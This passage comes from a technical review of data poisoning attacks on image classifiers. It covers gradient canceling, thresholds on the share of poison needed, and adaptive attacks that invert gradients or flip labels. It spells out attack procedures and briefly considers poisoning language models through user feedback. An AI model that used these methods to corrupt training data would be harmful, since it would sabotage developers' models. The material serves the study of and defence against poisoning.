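| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison designed on the convolutional network worked on all three models, while poison designed on the simpler surrogates mostly failed on other models. The convolutional network's poison also harmed logistic regression more than the poison designed for logistic regression did. The attack had therefore failed to find more harmful poison even for a convex model, where the total gradient should be most reliable.

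Filtering made little difference. Removing the 3% of training examples with the highest loss reduced the damage to the networks by only 0.01 points. Sever, which removes examples with unusual gradients, was the most effective defence tested, but the convolutional network still lost 0.98 points.

### Poisoning a classifier on fixed features

Many developers now take a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on the features it outputs. This should help an attacker, because training the classifier is a convex problem. The Hessian is small, and most of the obstacles to predicting how a deep network will respond to poison disappear.

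Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 poisoned images, a ratio of 3%. They used two frozen networks, both pre-trained without labels: a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 itself and a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Linear classifiers on their features reached 89.71% and 93.03% accuracy on clean data.

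Their main attack was gradient canceling, which chooses a damaged set of parameters in advance and looks for poison that would make training stop there. When the attacker could insert feature vectors directly, bypassing the frozen network, accuracy fell by 36.61 points on the ResNet-18 features and 43.02 on the ResNet-50 features. The linear classifier was therefore extremely fragile, even to fairly small changes in the features.

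A real attacker, however, has to submit images. Poisoned images with no limit on pixel values lowered the two classifiers' accuracy by 29.54 and 39.35 points, but they looked like noise and contained values over 100 times larger than normal. When Lu and colleagues kept the pixels within the normal range and penalized differences from a clean image, accuracy fell by only 2.50 and 4.40 points. These limits reduced the attack's effect on ResNet-18 by 27 points, whereas Lu and colleagues put the reduction at about ten points when the whole network is trained.

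They then split the problem into stages, first computing harmful feature vectors, then finding the training image with the closest features to each one, and finally adjusting its pixels to bring the features closer. This raised the loss on ResNet-18 features to 6.30 points while keeping pixel values in the normal range. On ResNet-50 features the loss was 21.53 points, but about 12% of the poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them reduced the loss to 7.21 points.

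Freezing the features thus made the learner much easier to poison, but it also made effective poison much harder to produce. Lu and colleagues were surprised that they could not produce the particular features they wanted, because research on adversarial examples has shown that small changes to an image can alter a network's features dramatically. Even perturbing every training image, with a method that leaves a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at about 20% accuracy, lowered the accuracy of the linear classifier on frozen ResNet-18 features by only 7.55 points.

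Lu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025), concludes that large differences between the pre-training data and the new task can make a model much more vulnerable. The ImageNet features were easier to poison in every comparison. But the two frozen networks also differed in size, pre-training method and number of features, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause.

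### What better optimization bought

The second-order term accounts for only part of the improvement over the older attacks. In the MNIST comparison by Lu and colleagues, pGAN, which has no such term, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.74 points, compared with 1.11 for total gradient descent ascent and 0.09 for back-gradient. Generating the poison points jointly and keeping them realistic may have mattered at least as much as calculating the learner's response more accurately.

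More accurate gradients can still make a large difference. Engstrom and colleagues used exact gradients, and their poisoned network was less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10, which reaches 83%. Their 14-point drop in accuracy can't be compared directly with the 5.54-point drop on ResNet-18, because the two attacks followed different rules. The 2022 attack had no explicit limit on pixel values. On frozen ResNet-18 features, limiting the poison roughly halved the drop it caused, from 4.28 points to 2.19.

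It is less clear that poor optimization explains the gap between simple and deep models. Poison optimized against the convolutional network raised that network's error by only 1.11 percentage points, but raised logistic regression's error by 3.22. However, the convolutional network's error started at just 0.87%, so it more than doubled, while logistic regression's rose by about 40%. Which model counts as more robust depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases in error.

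The difficulty is different with frozen features. The attacker knew which parameters to aim for and which feature vectors would produce them, but could not find ordinary-looking images with those features. Such images may exist but be hard to find, or the frozen network may not map any permitted image to the required features.

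## Which damaged models a given amount of poison can produce

Poisoning attacks may have weak results because the search for effective poison was poor or because there is a real limit on what poison can do. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tried to determine which. They first damaged models without using poison, then worked out how much poison it would take for training to produce the same damaged models.

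### Overwriting the weights

Anyone who can edit a network's weights can ruin it with tiny changes. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then move every weight by the maximum allowed amount, 0.001, in the direction that increases the loss. This lowered the accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, from 72.5% to 22.2% on ImageNet and from 94.3% to 36.1% on CIFAR-10. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, because in a space with millions of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a small step along it hardly increases the loss.

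Lu and colleagues compared this direct corruption with their 2022 attack, total gradient descent ascent, at 3% poison on MNIST. The distances in the table are changes in the weights relative to the size of the original weights, and the losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Distance moved by 3% poison | Accuracy lost to poison | Lost to direct corruption, distance 0.5 | Lost to direct corruption, distance 1 |
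|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

The poison moved the logistic regression model's parameters more than twice as far as the stronger direct corruption did, but caused only about a twenty-fifth of the damage. So the poisoned models moved far enough to become much worse, but in fairly harmless directions.

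Direct corruption does not find the worst possible change either. The convolutional network lost 27.13 points under random changes at a distance of 0.1, but only 0.44 under the gradient step at the same distance. Sun and colleagues found the reverse. This result suggests that a single gradient step is a crude way to find bad parameters in these small models.

### When training can come to rest at a damaged model

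Training settles, at least approximately, where the average gradient over the training set is zero. Let w be the damaged parameters that the attacker wants, and write g(clean) and g(poison) for the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at w. Lu and colleagues call w reachable at poison share λ if some permitted poison satisfies

(1 − λ)·g(clean) + λ·g(poison) = 0.

Dividing by 1 − λ and rearranging gives g(poison) = −g(clean)/ε, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. At a damaged model, the clean examples pull the parameters back towards better values, and the poison has to cancel that pull. If there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the average poisoned gradient must be as large as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. If ε is 3%, it must be 33 times as large.

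Koh and colleagues had already argued informally that a little poison is unlikely to produce parameters with a high loss on clean data, because some other parameters will probably have a lower total loss and training will reach those instead. The equation makes this precise. If it has no solution, no attack can make training converge to w, however much computation the attacker has.

Whether the poison can pull hard enough depends on the loss function. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalizes the squared error, puts no limit on the pull of one example. In the earlier one-parameter example, which is of this kind, the clean loss is ½(θ − 2)², and adding a poisoned point at p makes the slope (θ − 2) + ε(θ − p). To make training settle at θ = 5, the attacker sets p to 105 with 3% poison, or to 1,005 with 0.3%. Any positive ratio works if the attacker can place the point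 far enough away. When Lu and colleagues tried this on a small synthetic dataset, their attack always reached its target, and the fewer poisoned points they used, the further those points lay from the clean data.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression does limit the pull. Let t be an example's margin under the target parameters: positive if the target classifies it correctly, negative if not, and larger in size the more confident the target is. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and the inner product of w with the example's gradient is

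−t / (1 + e^t).

A misclassified example has a positive inner product, which favours shrinking w and grows without limit as the mistake becomes more confident. A correctly classified example has a negative inner product, which favours enlarging w but never falls below about −0.278.

A harmful target misclassifies many clean examples, so ⟨w, g(clean)⟩, the average of these inner products over the clean data, tends to be positive. To bring the total to zero, the attacker needs poison that the target classifies correctly, and each poisoned example can offset at most 0.278. An example reaches this maximum at a margin of about 1.28, where the target assigns its label a probability of 78%. At a much smaller margin, the example contributes little along w. At a much larger margin, the target already fits the example so well that its loss is almost flat.

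Lu and colleagues therefore obtain a minimum poison ratio,

τ = max(⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

W is the Lambert function, and W(1/e) ≈ 0.278 is the number x that solves x·e^x = 1/e. If the inner product is 0.1, then τ = 0.1/0.278 ≈ 0.36, so the attacker needs at least about 36 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones to produce w, whichever points they choose. Any higher ratio is enough if the attacker may use any input. If the inner product is negative, any positive ratio is enough.

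Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 200 points in four clusters, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. They chose target models that misclassify every point, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero only when the poison ratio reached τ. The pattern was similar on ten-dimensional synthetic data and on handwritten ones and sevens, but the attack tended to need more poison than τ, which they attribute to harder optimization.

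### The same mistakes with less confidence

τ depends on the target's confidence as well as on its mistakes. Suppose a target gives every clean example a margin of the same size, positive for the ones it classifies correctly and negative for the rest. The formula then gives these thresholds.

| Clean examples misclassified | τ with margins of ±2 | τ with margins of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
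| 20% | 58% | 0 |
| 30% | 130% | 11% |
| 40% | 202% | 47% |

Halving w halves every margin without changing any predictions, so the two columns describe equally inaccurate classifiers. Lu and colleagues note that τ tends to zero as w shrinks. Therefore, for logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, a small amount of poison can reproduce the predictions of any linear classifier, however inaccurate, but with low confidence. The poisoned inputs must be extreme, because with a smaller w, a point must lie further out to have the necessary margin.

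A target can also be hard to reach even if it is no worse than the clean model. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points on a line, the outer two labelled "plus" and the middle one "minus". Logistic regression does best by predicting "plus" everywhere with a probability of two-thirds. Doubling its parameters raises the probability to 80% without changing the predicted labels, but τ for this target is 67%. At a poison ratio of 52%, their attack failed to reach the target at every learning rate they tried. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 51%, and the attack succeeded immediately.

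### More classes and more layers

With c classes, the constant in the formula becomes W((c − 1)/e), which is about 1.10 for ten classes. One poisoned example can then offset roughly four times as much as with two classes, so the threshold is about a quarter as high. Reaching the multi-class threshold is necessary to produce a given damaged model, but may not be sufficient.

In a deep network, Lu and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer, treating the output of the earlier layers as its input. To make the network settle at w, poison must cancel the last layer's gradient, so a ratio below the threshold still rules w out. But the poison must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which the formula doesn't include, so a ratio above the threshold doesn't guarantee that poison can produce w.

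In their main results, Lu and colleagues use the two-class constant even for datasets with many classes, because they found that it better predicted what their attack could do. The resulting values of τ are about four times the proven minimum for datasets with ten classes. For example, they report τ = 1.29 for their ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10, where the proven minimum is about 0.33. For TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes, the values are about 11 times the minimum.

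One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. It used models that total gradient descent ascent had produced with 100% poison, a ratio of 1, as targets to reproduce. For the logistic regression model, the paper reports τ = 2.33. That cannot be the true minimum ratio, since a ratio of 1 had already produced the model, unless training had stopped well short of a zero gradient. The ten-class constant would reduce τ to about 0.59, which is consistent with a ratio of 1 having been enough.

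### Gradient canceling

The definition of reachability can also be used to design an attack. An attacker who has already chosen w can search directly for poison that satisfies the equation, without predicting where training will end up. Koh and colleagues introduced this method for linear classifiers and called it the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum. On Enron emails it raised test error to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for their attack based on influence functions, and it was fast enough to run on the IMDB reviews, where the influence attack was too slow.

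Lu and colleagues extended the method to deep networks and called it gradient canceling. It works as follows.

1. Train a model on clean data and corrupt its weights directly to obtain the target w.
2. Compute g(clean) at w. It stays fixed from here on.
3. Copy a random sample of clean training images to serve as the initial poison, and keep their labels.
4. Compute g(poison) at w, and adjust the poisoned pixels to reduce the squared length of g(clean) + ε·g(poison).
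5. If there is a limit on pixel values, move any pixel outside it back to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, for 1,000 passes in their experiments, then retrain a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images and measure the damage.

The attacker keeps the weights fixed at the target w while designing the poison, so the search doesn't require training the model or inverting a Hessian. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. This removes the bilevel problem, but the attacker now has to choose a good target.

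A more heavily corrupted target does more damage but usually has a higher τ. Lu and colleagues prepared several targets with different amounts of corruption and kept those for which the attack could cancel most of the gradient at a poisoning ratio near τ. They then picked the one that lost the most accuracy on validation data.

### Results at 3%, 10% and 100% poison

The table gives each model's drop in accuracy, in percentage points. The second column is the drop from installing the target weights directly, which is the drop the attack tries to reproduce.

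| Model and dataset | Target itself | τ | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Ratio equal to τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
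| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

Total gradient descent ascent lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points at 3% poison, 6.28 at 10% and 17.21 at 100%. On ResNet-34, the drops were 4.42, 6.52 and 14.33 points. Gradient matching, an older method that Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison, lowered the two networks' accuracy by 6.01 and 5.53 points at 3%, the smallest amount tested. The new attack did more than twice as much damage as either method at that amount, but on ResNet-18 it was only slightly ahead of total gradient descent ascent at 100%. Indiscriminate poisoning has therefore struggled against deep networks partly because earlier attackers searched badly for effective poison.

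### Whether the threshold limits the damage

At a ratio equal to τ, every model lost nearly as much accuracy as its target, which is consistent with a barrier. But much smaller ratios also caused large losses. Reaching the ResNet-18 target requires 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones by the two-class formula, or about 33 by the weaker ten-class formula, yet three per 100 caused 63% of the target's drop in accuracy. Logistic regression had 90% of its target's drop at 10% poison, less than a tenth of its τ. If the barrier applied to harm in general, accuracy should have stayed high until the ratio approached τ and then fallen sharply.

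The threshold shows up in the gradients. When Lu and colleagues fixed the ratio at 100% on MNIST and chose targets with a higher τ, the gradient at the target levelled off above zero. The further τ was above the ratio, the higher the gradient levelled off. For the networks, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because an optimizer that had got stuck would leave a similar nonzero gradient.

Poison can do great harm even when it doesn't reach its target parameters. Koh and colleagues had already noticed this with linear classifiers, where aiming at very bad parameters that the poison could not reach sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching milder ones. All the 3% results in the table come from targets far beyond the budget, so they are not the most damage that 3% of poison can do. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights, the loss at 3% poison rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points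 for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 for the three-layer network, and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional network.

To prove that 3% poison cannot lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 20 points, someone would have to show that it cannot produce any setting of the weights with accuracy that low. The definition allows for a set of targets, but this set is far too large to check one by one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on specific target parameters is a limitation, since an attacker who only wants lower accuracy does not need any particular model.

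### Why a zero gradient is not enough

Even if the gradient at w is zero, training may end somewhere else. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so a zero gradient identifies it. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker can have a guarantee in that setting. The attack trains a model on the current mix of clean and poisoned data, finds the input on which that model's loss most exceeds the target model's, adds the input to the poison and repeats. With suitable regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, the largest excess shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T after T poisoned points, so the trained model approaches the target model.

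There is no such guarantee for deep networks, because they have many minima and retraining from new random weights may never come near w. The gradient can also be zero at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Lu and colleagues mention adding conditions on curvature or stability to the definition but do not develop the idea.

The experiments measure accuracy after retraining, so the reported damage is real whether or not training reached the target. Training clearly missed the target in at least one case. With the halved target and 100% poison, logistic regression lost 79.55 points of accuracy, nearly nine more than the target itself, even though the target should have been easiest to reach with a linear model.

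### Poison within the normal range of pixel values

The attack needs a few poisoned images to cancel the gradient of a whole clean dataset, and an image can produce a much larger gradient if its pixel values are very large. In Lu and colleagues' frozen-feature experiments, the unrestricted poison was about 100 times larger than clean images at a poison ratio of 3%, and about five times larger at 100%. A developer could remove such images by checking the range of their pixel values.

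Lu and colleagues repeated the attack on the MNIST models trained in 2023, this time clipping the poison to the range of the clean data. They also ran Sever, the gradient-based filter, on both the clipped and unclipped versions. The table gives the accuracy lost at 3% poison.

| Model | Unclipped | Clipped | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
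| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |

Clipping the poison reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.55 to 5.87 points, and Sever reduced it further to 4.36. Clipped poison is also harder for Sever to detect, since the defence recovered only 1.51 points when the poison was clipped, compared with 4.00 when it was not. Two other defences, one based on influence functions and one that trains on randomly perturbed copies of the data, each recovered less than a point on this network. Even after clipping and Sever, gradient canceling did about four times as much damage as total gradient descent ascent did with no defence.

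The headline MNIST results match the unclipped column, apart from a small discrepancy for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues report no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so the losses of 13.73 and 13.22 points should be read as results for unrestricted pixel values. Among the published MNIST results, clipping reduced the damage by close to ten points, the figure Lu and colleagues later gave for fully trained models, only for logistic regression. It reduced the damage to the two networks by about three and four points, which was still a large part of the total.

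In Engstrom and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the attack had almost no effect when pixels stayed within the normal range, while their own attack still did great damage. They replaced clean images with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned ones to the clean set, but this probably made little difference. When Lu and colleagues replaced randomly chosen clean images on MNIST, the convolutional network lost 9.62 points, compared with 9.55 when they added images. Engstrom and colleagues' attack also did not aim at a particular damaged model, so it could produce any harmful model that the permitted images allowed.

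## Poison that is recomputed while the network trains

Nearly all the attackers described so far had to finish their poison before the victim's training began. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) call such attackers static in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. A dynamic attacker watches the model as it learns and chooses each new poisoned example in response.

Adaptive poison avoids most of the bilevel problem, because an attacker who can see the current weights only has to predict how the poison will affect the next training step, rather than the outcome of the whole run.

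### Arbitrary gradients and gradients that come from data

The idea comes from research on federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, each participant computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the weights. A dishonest participant can carry out a gradient attack by sending any numbers it likes instead of its true gradient.

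Averaging gives no protection against it. If the attacker contributes a share λ of the gradients, the server applies

(1 − λ)·g(clean) + λ·g(attack).

An attacker whose share of the average update is λ can turn that average into any chosen update v by sending g(attack) = [v − (1 − λ)·g(clean)]/λ. If λ is 1%, exactly reversing the clean update takes a gradient 199 times as large as the clean one, pointing the opposite way.

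An attacker who can only submit data has to find a valid example with that gradient, and there may be none. An image has far fewer pixel values than a typical deep network has weights, so images can produce only a small fraction of the possible gradients. Gradient canceling faces the same restriction and has to balance the gradients at one damaged model chosen in advance, while an adaptive attacker only needs to push the current weights in a bad direction repeatedly.

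### Why recomputing gains little in a convex model

In the one-parameter example, suppose the poisoned point can lie anywhere up to 12 and the attacker wants θ to be as large as possible. The best choice is 12 at every step, so watching the training doesn't help the attacker.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a much more general version in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), where "Byzantine" describes participants who may behave arbitrarily. In their setting, each participant trains a local model, and a penalty ties the local models to a shared global one. If a gradient attack settles to a constant gradient and brings the global model to some target, then a fixed dataset exists that brings the global model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

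The proof replaces the gradient attack with poisoned data in two stages. First, once the attack has settled, the attacker sends the same gradient in every round, and an honest participant with a suitable local model would send that gradient too. Second, the attacker labels enough data with this local model for training to recover it. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and local models that approach the model that labelled their data as the amount of data grows.

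To demonstrate this, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest participants, who together held 60,000 images. An attacker with 2,000 fixed images made the global model classify zeros as ones, ones as twos, and so on. The attacker had two advantages that an ordinary poisoner lacks. First, the penalty used here makes the global model a plain average of the local ones, so one extreme local model can move it anywhere. Second, the attacker's images had pixel values outside the normal range. With normal pixel values, the attack needed many more images.

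Deep networks do not generally meet the third condition. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so data cannot determine a single set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues can extend the result only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are frozen, and only if the attacker can make inputs with any desired features. Lu and colleagues had great trouble doing that with ordinary-looking images.

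*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) later showed that, for some non-convex losses, a well-defended learner must accept error of the same order whether it faces arbitrary gradients or poisoned data. But the result assumes that the slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a bad model. It also concerns worst-case guarantees, and does not establish how much harm an attacker can do to a particular deep network.

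### Searching for images with a malicious gradient

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested the question on deep networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They adapted gradient inversion, which is used to violate privacy in federated learning. An eavesdropper intercepts a participant's gradient, then adjusts the pixels of a blank or random image until it produces a similar gradient, recovering something like the private original. Bouaziz and colleagues instead start from a malicious gradient and look for an image that produces a similar one. Such an image may not exist, whereas an intercepted gradient is known to have come from one.

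Their attacker knows the current weights, the optimizer and the rule for combining gradients, but cannot see which clean images the victim will use next. At every training step, the attacker estimates the clean gradient from a separate set of similar images, chooses a malicious gradient, searches for images that imitate it and adds them to the victim's batch. Pixel values stay within the normal range. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three kinds of malicious gradient:

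- Gradient ascent aims to reverse the combined update, so that training raises the loss.
- The orthogonal attack aims to make the combined update perpendicular to the clean one, so that training stalls.
- "Little is Enough" takes the average clean gradient and shifts each of its entries by a multiple of that entry's normal variation, so that the result resembles an honest gradient.

The main victim was a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, which reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%) without poison. When the attacker could send arbitrary gradients and the victim simply averaged all the gradients it received, controlling 1% of them was enough for all three attacks to keep the network's accuracy at chance.

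Poisoned images worked less reliably. When they made up 1% of the data, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack at most slowed training slightly. Little is Enough made three of four runs diverge when the victim used averaging and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimizer that moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning to reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance.

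The 1% is a share of each batch, and the attacker makes new poisoned images for every batch. Over the 50 passes of a full run, the attacker makes about half as many different poisoned images as there are clean ones. Each appears only once, so they still make up 1% of what the network trains on, but an attacker limited to a fixed set equal to 1% of the training data would have far fewer images to work with.

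### Which victims resisted

The choice of optimizer made the largest difference. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so one very large gradient cannot change the weights much. With Adam, poisoning 1% of the images lowered the convolutional network's best validation accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 20%, gradient ascent lowered it from 67.1% to 61.2%, and the network reached its best accuracy on the 34th pass over the data instead of the fourth. That delay would still matter to a developer who pays for computing time. Arbitrary gradients had defeated Adam at 1%, so the poisoned images failed at that share because the attacker could not find images with sufficiently harmful gradients.

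Bouaziz and colleagues also replaced averaging with MultiKrum, which discards gradients that lie far from the others. When set to tolerate 10% bad gradients, it removed almost all the images made by gradient ascent at shares of up to 10%. It let through over 90% of the images made by the Little is Enough attack, which drastically lowered accuracy at a 5% share. However, images that passed the filter did not always do damage, and MultiKrum made the network more robust overall.

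A small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, was trained with Adam and took much larger shares of poison than the convolutional network before its accuracy collapsed. The ranking of the attacks also changed. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack could ruin the transformer, while Little is Enough only slowed its learning.

The attack also weakened as limits on the poisoned images tightened. It did the most damage with unrestricted pixel values and the least when every poisoned image had to stay very close to a genuine one. Saving the best model before training diverged also limited the damage. The collapse at 1% therefore depended on a basic optimizer, plain averaging and a victim that kept training a failing model.

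### Choosing new labels at each round

An adaptive attacker may not need to create new images. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only the labels of some existing images and chooses which labels to change anew in each round. The attacker scores every possible change by how far it would turn the gradient away from the one computed on unpoisoned data, then makes the highest-scoring changes that the budget allows. For logistic regression with averaging, this is provably the best choice by that measure for a single step, though not necessarily for the whole training run.

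On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally damaged both logistic regression and a two-layer network more than the same number of random flips did. Flipping a few labels in a large pool, where the attacker had more images to choose from, also tended to do more harm than flipping most of the labels in a small one, even when the number of flips was the same. A filter based on gradient length would have missed the attack, because the attacker's gradients were on average at most 3% longer than honest ones.

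Random flipping is a weak comparison, however. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not test flips that an attacker optimized once and then kept fixed, so the advantage may come from choosing labels well rather than from choosing them again in each round. A two-layer network is also much shallower than the networks on which label flipping has usually failed.

### Poison made from inactive neurons

Gradient inversion can also produce fixed poison. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to exploit a weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative. A neuron whose input is negative for every training example passes back no gradient, so it may never become active again. If this happens to many neurons, the network becomes hard to train.

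Li and colleagues first put their own copy of the network into a bad state. In one version of the attack, they trained the copy on examples in an order that drove down the weights of one layer. In the other, they rearranged the copy's weights to concentrate the negative ones. They then generated images whose gradients in that state pointed in nearly the same direction as a reference gradient for a chosen digit, and added 200 of these images, all labelled as that digit, to the 60,000 MNIST training images. The victim network started from its own random weights and trained on the shuffled set, so the attacker had no influence once training began.

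After five passes over the data, the victim reached about 96% accuracy without poison. At a poison ratio of 0.33%, the first version of the attack lowered this to 86–88% for nine of the ten digits, and the second lowered it to about 87% for eight of them.

The result is striking, but Li and colleagues tested only one fully connected network, ran each condition once and stopped after five passes. Even in that time, the network recovered in several conditions. In the second version, accuracy with images labelled "six" rose from about 87% to about 94% in the last pass. Adding 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, did less lasting harm than adding most of the sets of 200, and the network returned to nearly its clean accuracy in both versions.

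The network may instead have stopped recognizing a single digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that misread one digit entirely and the others normally would also lose nine or ten points of accuracy. Sudden recoveries would fit this explanation too. Li and colleagues reported only overall accuracy and did not measure how many neurons were inactive, so it is unclear whether the network got worse in general or failed on a single digit.

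### How much an attacker loses by committing in advance

Poison that is recomputed at every training step can reduce a deep network to chance accuracy with a 1% share, whereas the same kind of network loses a few points to 3% of fixed poison. A fixed image becomes less useful to the attacker as training proceeds, because its gradient changes with the weights and usually shrinks as the network learns to fit it. An adaptive attacker can replace the image as soon as that happens. Much of the resistance in earlier experiments therefore probably came from requiring the attacker to choose the poison before training started.

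This is only probable, because nobody has isolated the effect of recomputing the poison. Bouaziz and colleagues gave their attacker the current weights, an endless supply of new images and a guaranteed place in every batch, all at once. A useful control would be to save the poisoned images from a run that diverged and add them to a new run as a fixed set. They also leave open how much damage an attacker could do by recomputing the poison only occasionally.

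Having to choose the poison before training doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. Engstrom and colleagues' fixed poison lowered a deep network's accuracy by 14 points when it made up 2.5% of the training data, while the adaptive attack, at 1%, lowered the accuracy of a network trained with Adam by less than one point. The networks and budgets differ, but a well-designed fixed attack can evidently do more harm than an adaptive attack does against a less fragile training procedure.

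### Who sees the weights during training

Few attackers could do what these experiments assume, because a company that trains a model on its own machines does not normally show outsiders the weights after every step. Bose and colleagues concede that an attacker who observes all of training may seem unrealistic. They assume one to prove limits on the worst case, and so far they have worked out such limits only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

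Federated learning is the clearest exception, since participants receive the current weights to do their work. But a participant who computes its own gradients can usually send a malicious one directly, without searching for an image that produces it. Poison becomes useful if the server computes the gradients itself or requires proof that they came from real data. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a poisoner could pass such a check by handing over the dataset and showing that every computation was correct. The attacker would also need to control a substantial share of the participants. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi cite earlier evidence that large federated systems, which can have thousands to billions of participants, are surprisingly resilient when attackers control only a few participants.

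Adaptive poisoning may also be possible against models that developers keep updating. Bose and colleagues give the example of language models fine-tuned on user feedback. A malicious user could see how the model's answers change after each update and adjust the next round of feedback. This user would see the model's outputs but not its weights, and would wait days or weeks between updates. The attacker could train a surrogate model to stand in for the weights, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect would make their attack less effective. Someone who plants pages for a web crawl has even less information, because the pages must be online before the developer collects the data, and the attacker sees nothing of the training that follows.

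## Memorizing poisoned points without changing other predictions

A deep network may also resist fixed poison because it has enough capacity to memorize each poisoned example as an exception.

1. A large network can fit every training example, including mislabelled ones.
2. It learns patterns that many examples share before it learns exceptions.
3. Fitting an exception changes its predictions only for very similar inputs.
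4. Scattered poison therefore costs little accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Good evidence supports the first two premises, at least when the errors are random. The third is less well supported, and an attacker who optimizes the poisoned points has no reason to scatter them.

### Fitting random labels

The classic evidence for the first premise comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave all the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. A small Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

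Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d features each. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

Wrong labels can harm a network's other predictions even when the network can fit them. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The argument therefore depends on how much each memorized error harms other predictions.

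### Patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. The networks learned the general patterns first, so accuracy on clean validation images peaked before they had fitted all the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures the two phases in a fully connected network trained on partly mislabelled data. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the original, correct label for 96.3% of the mislabelled training examples when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and for 82.8% when 80% were corrupted. It had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels by then, but 96–98% after 200 passes. Test accuracy peaked between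 the third and sixth passes and declined as the network memorized the wrong labels.

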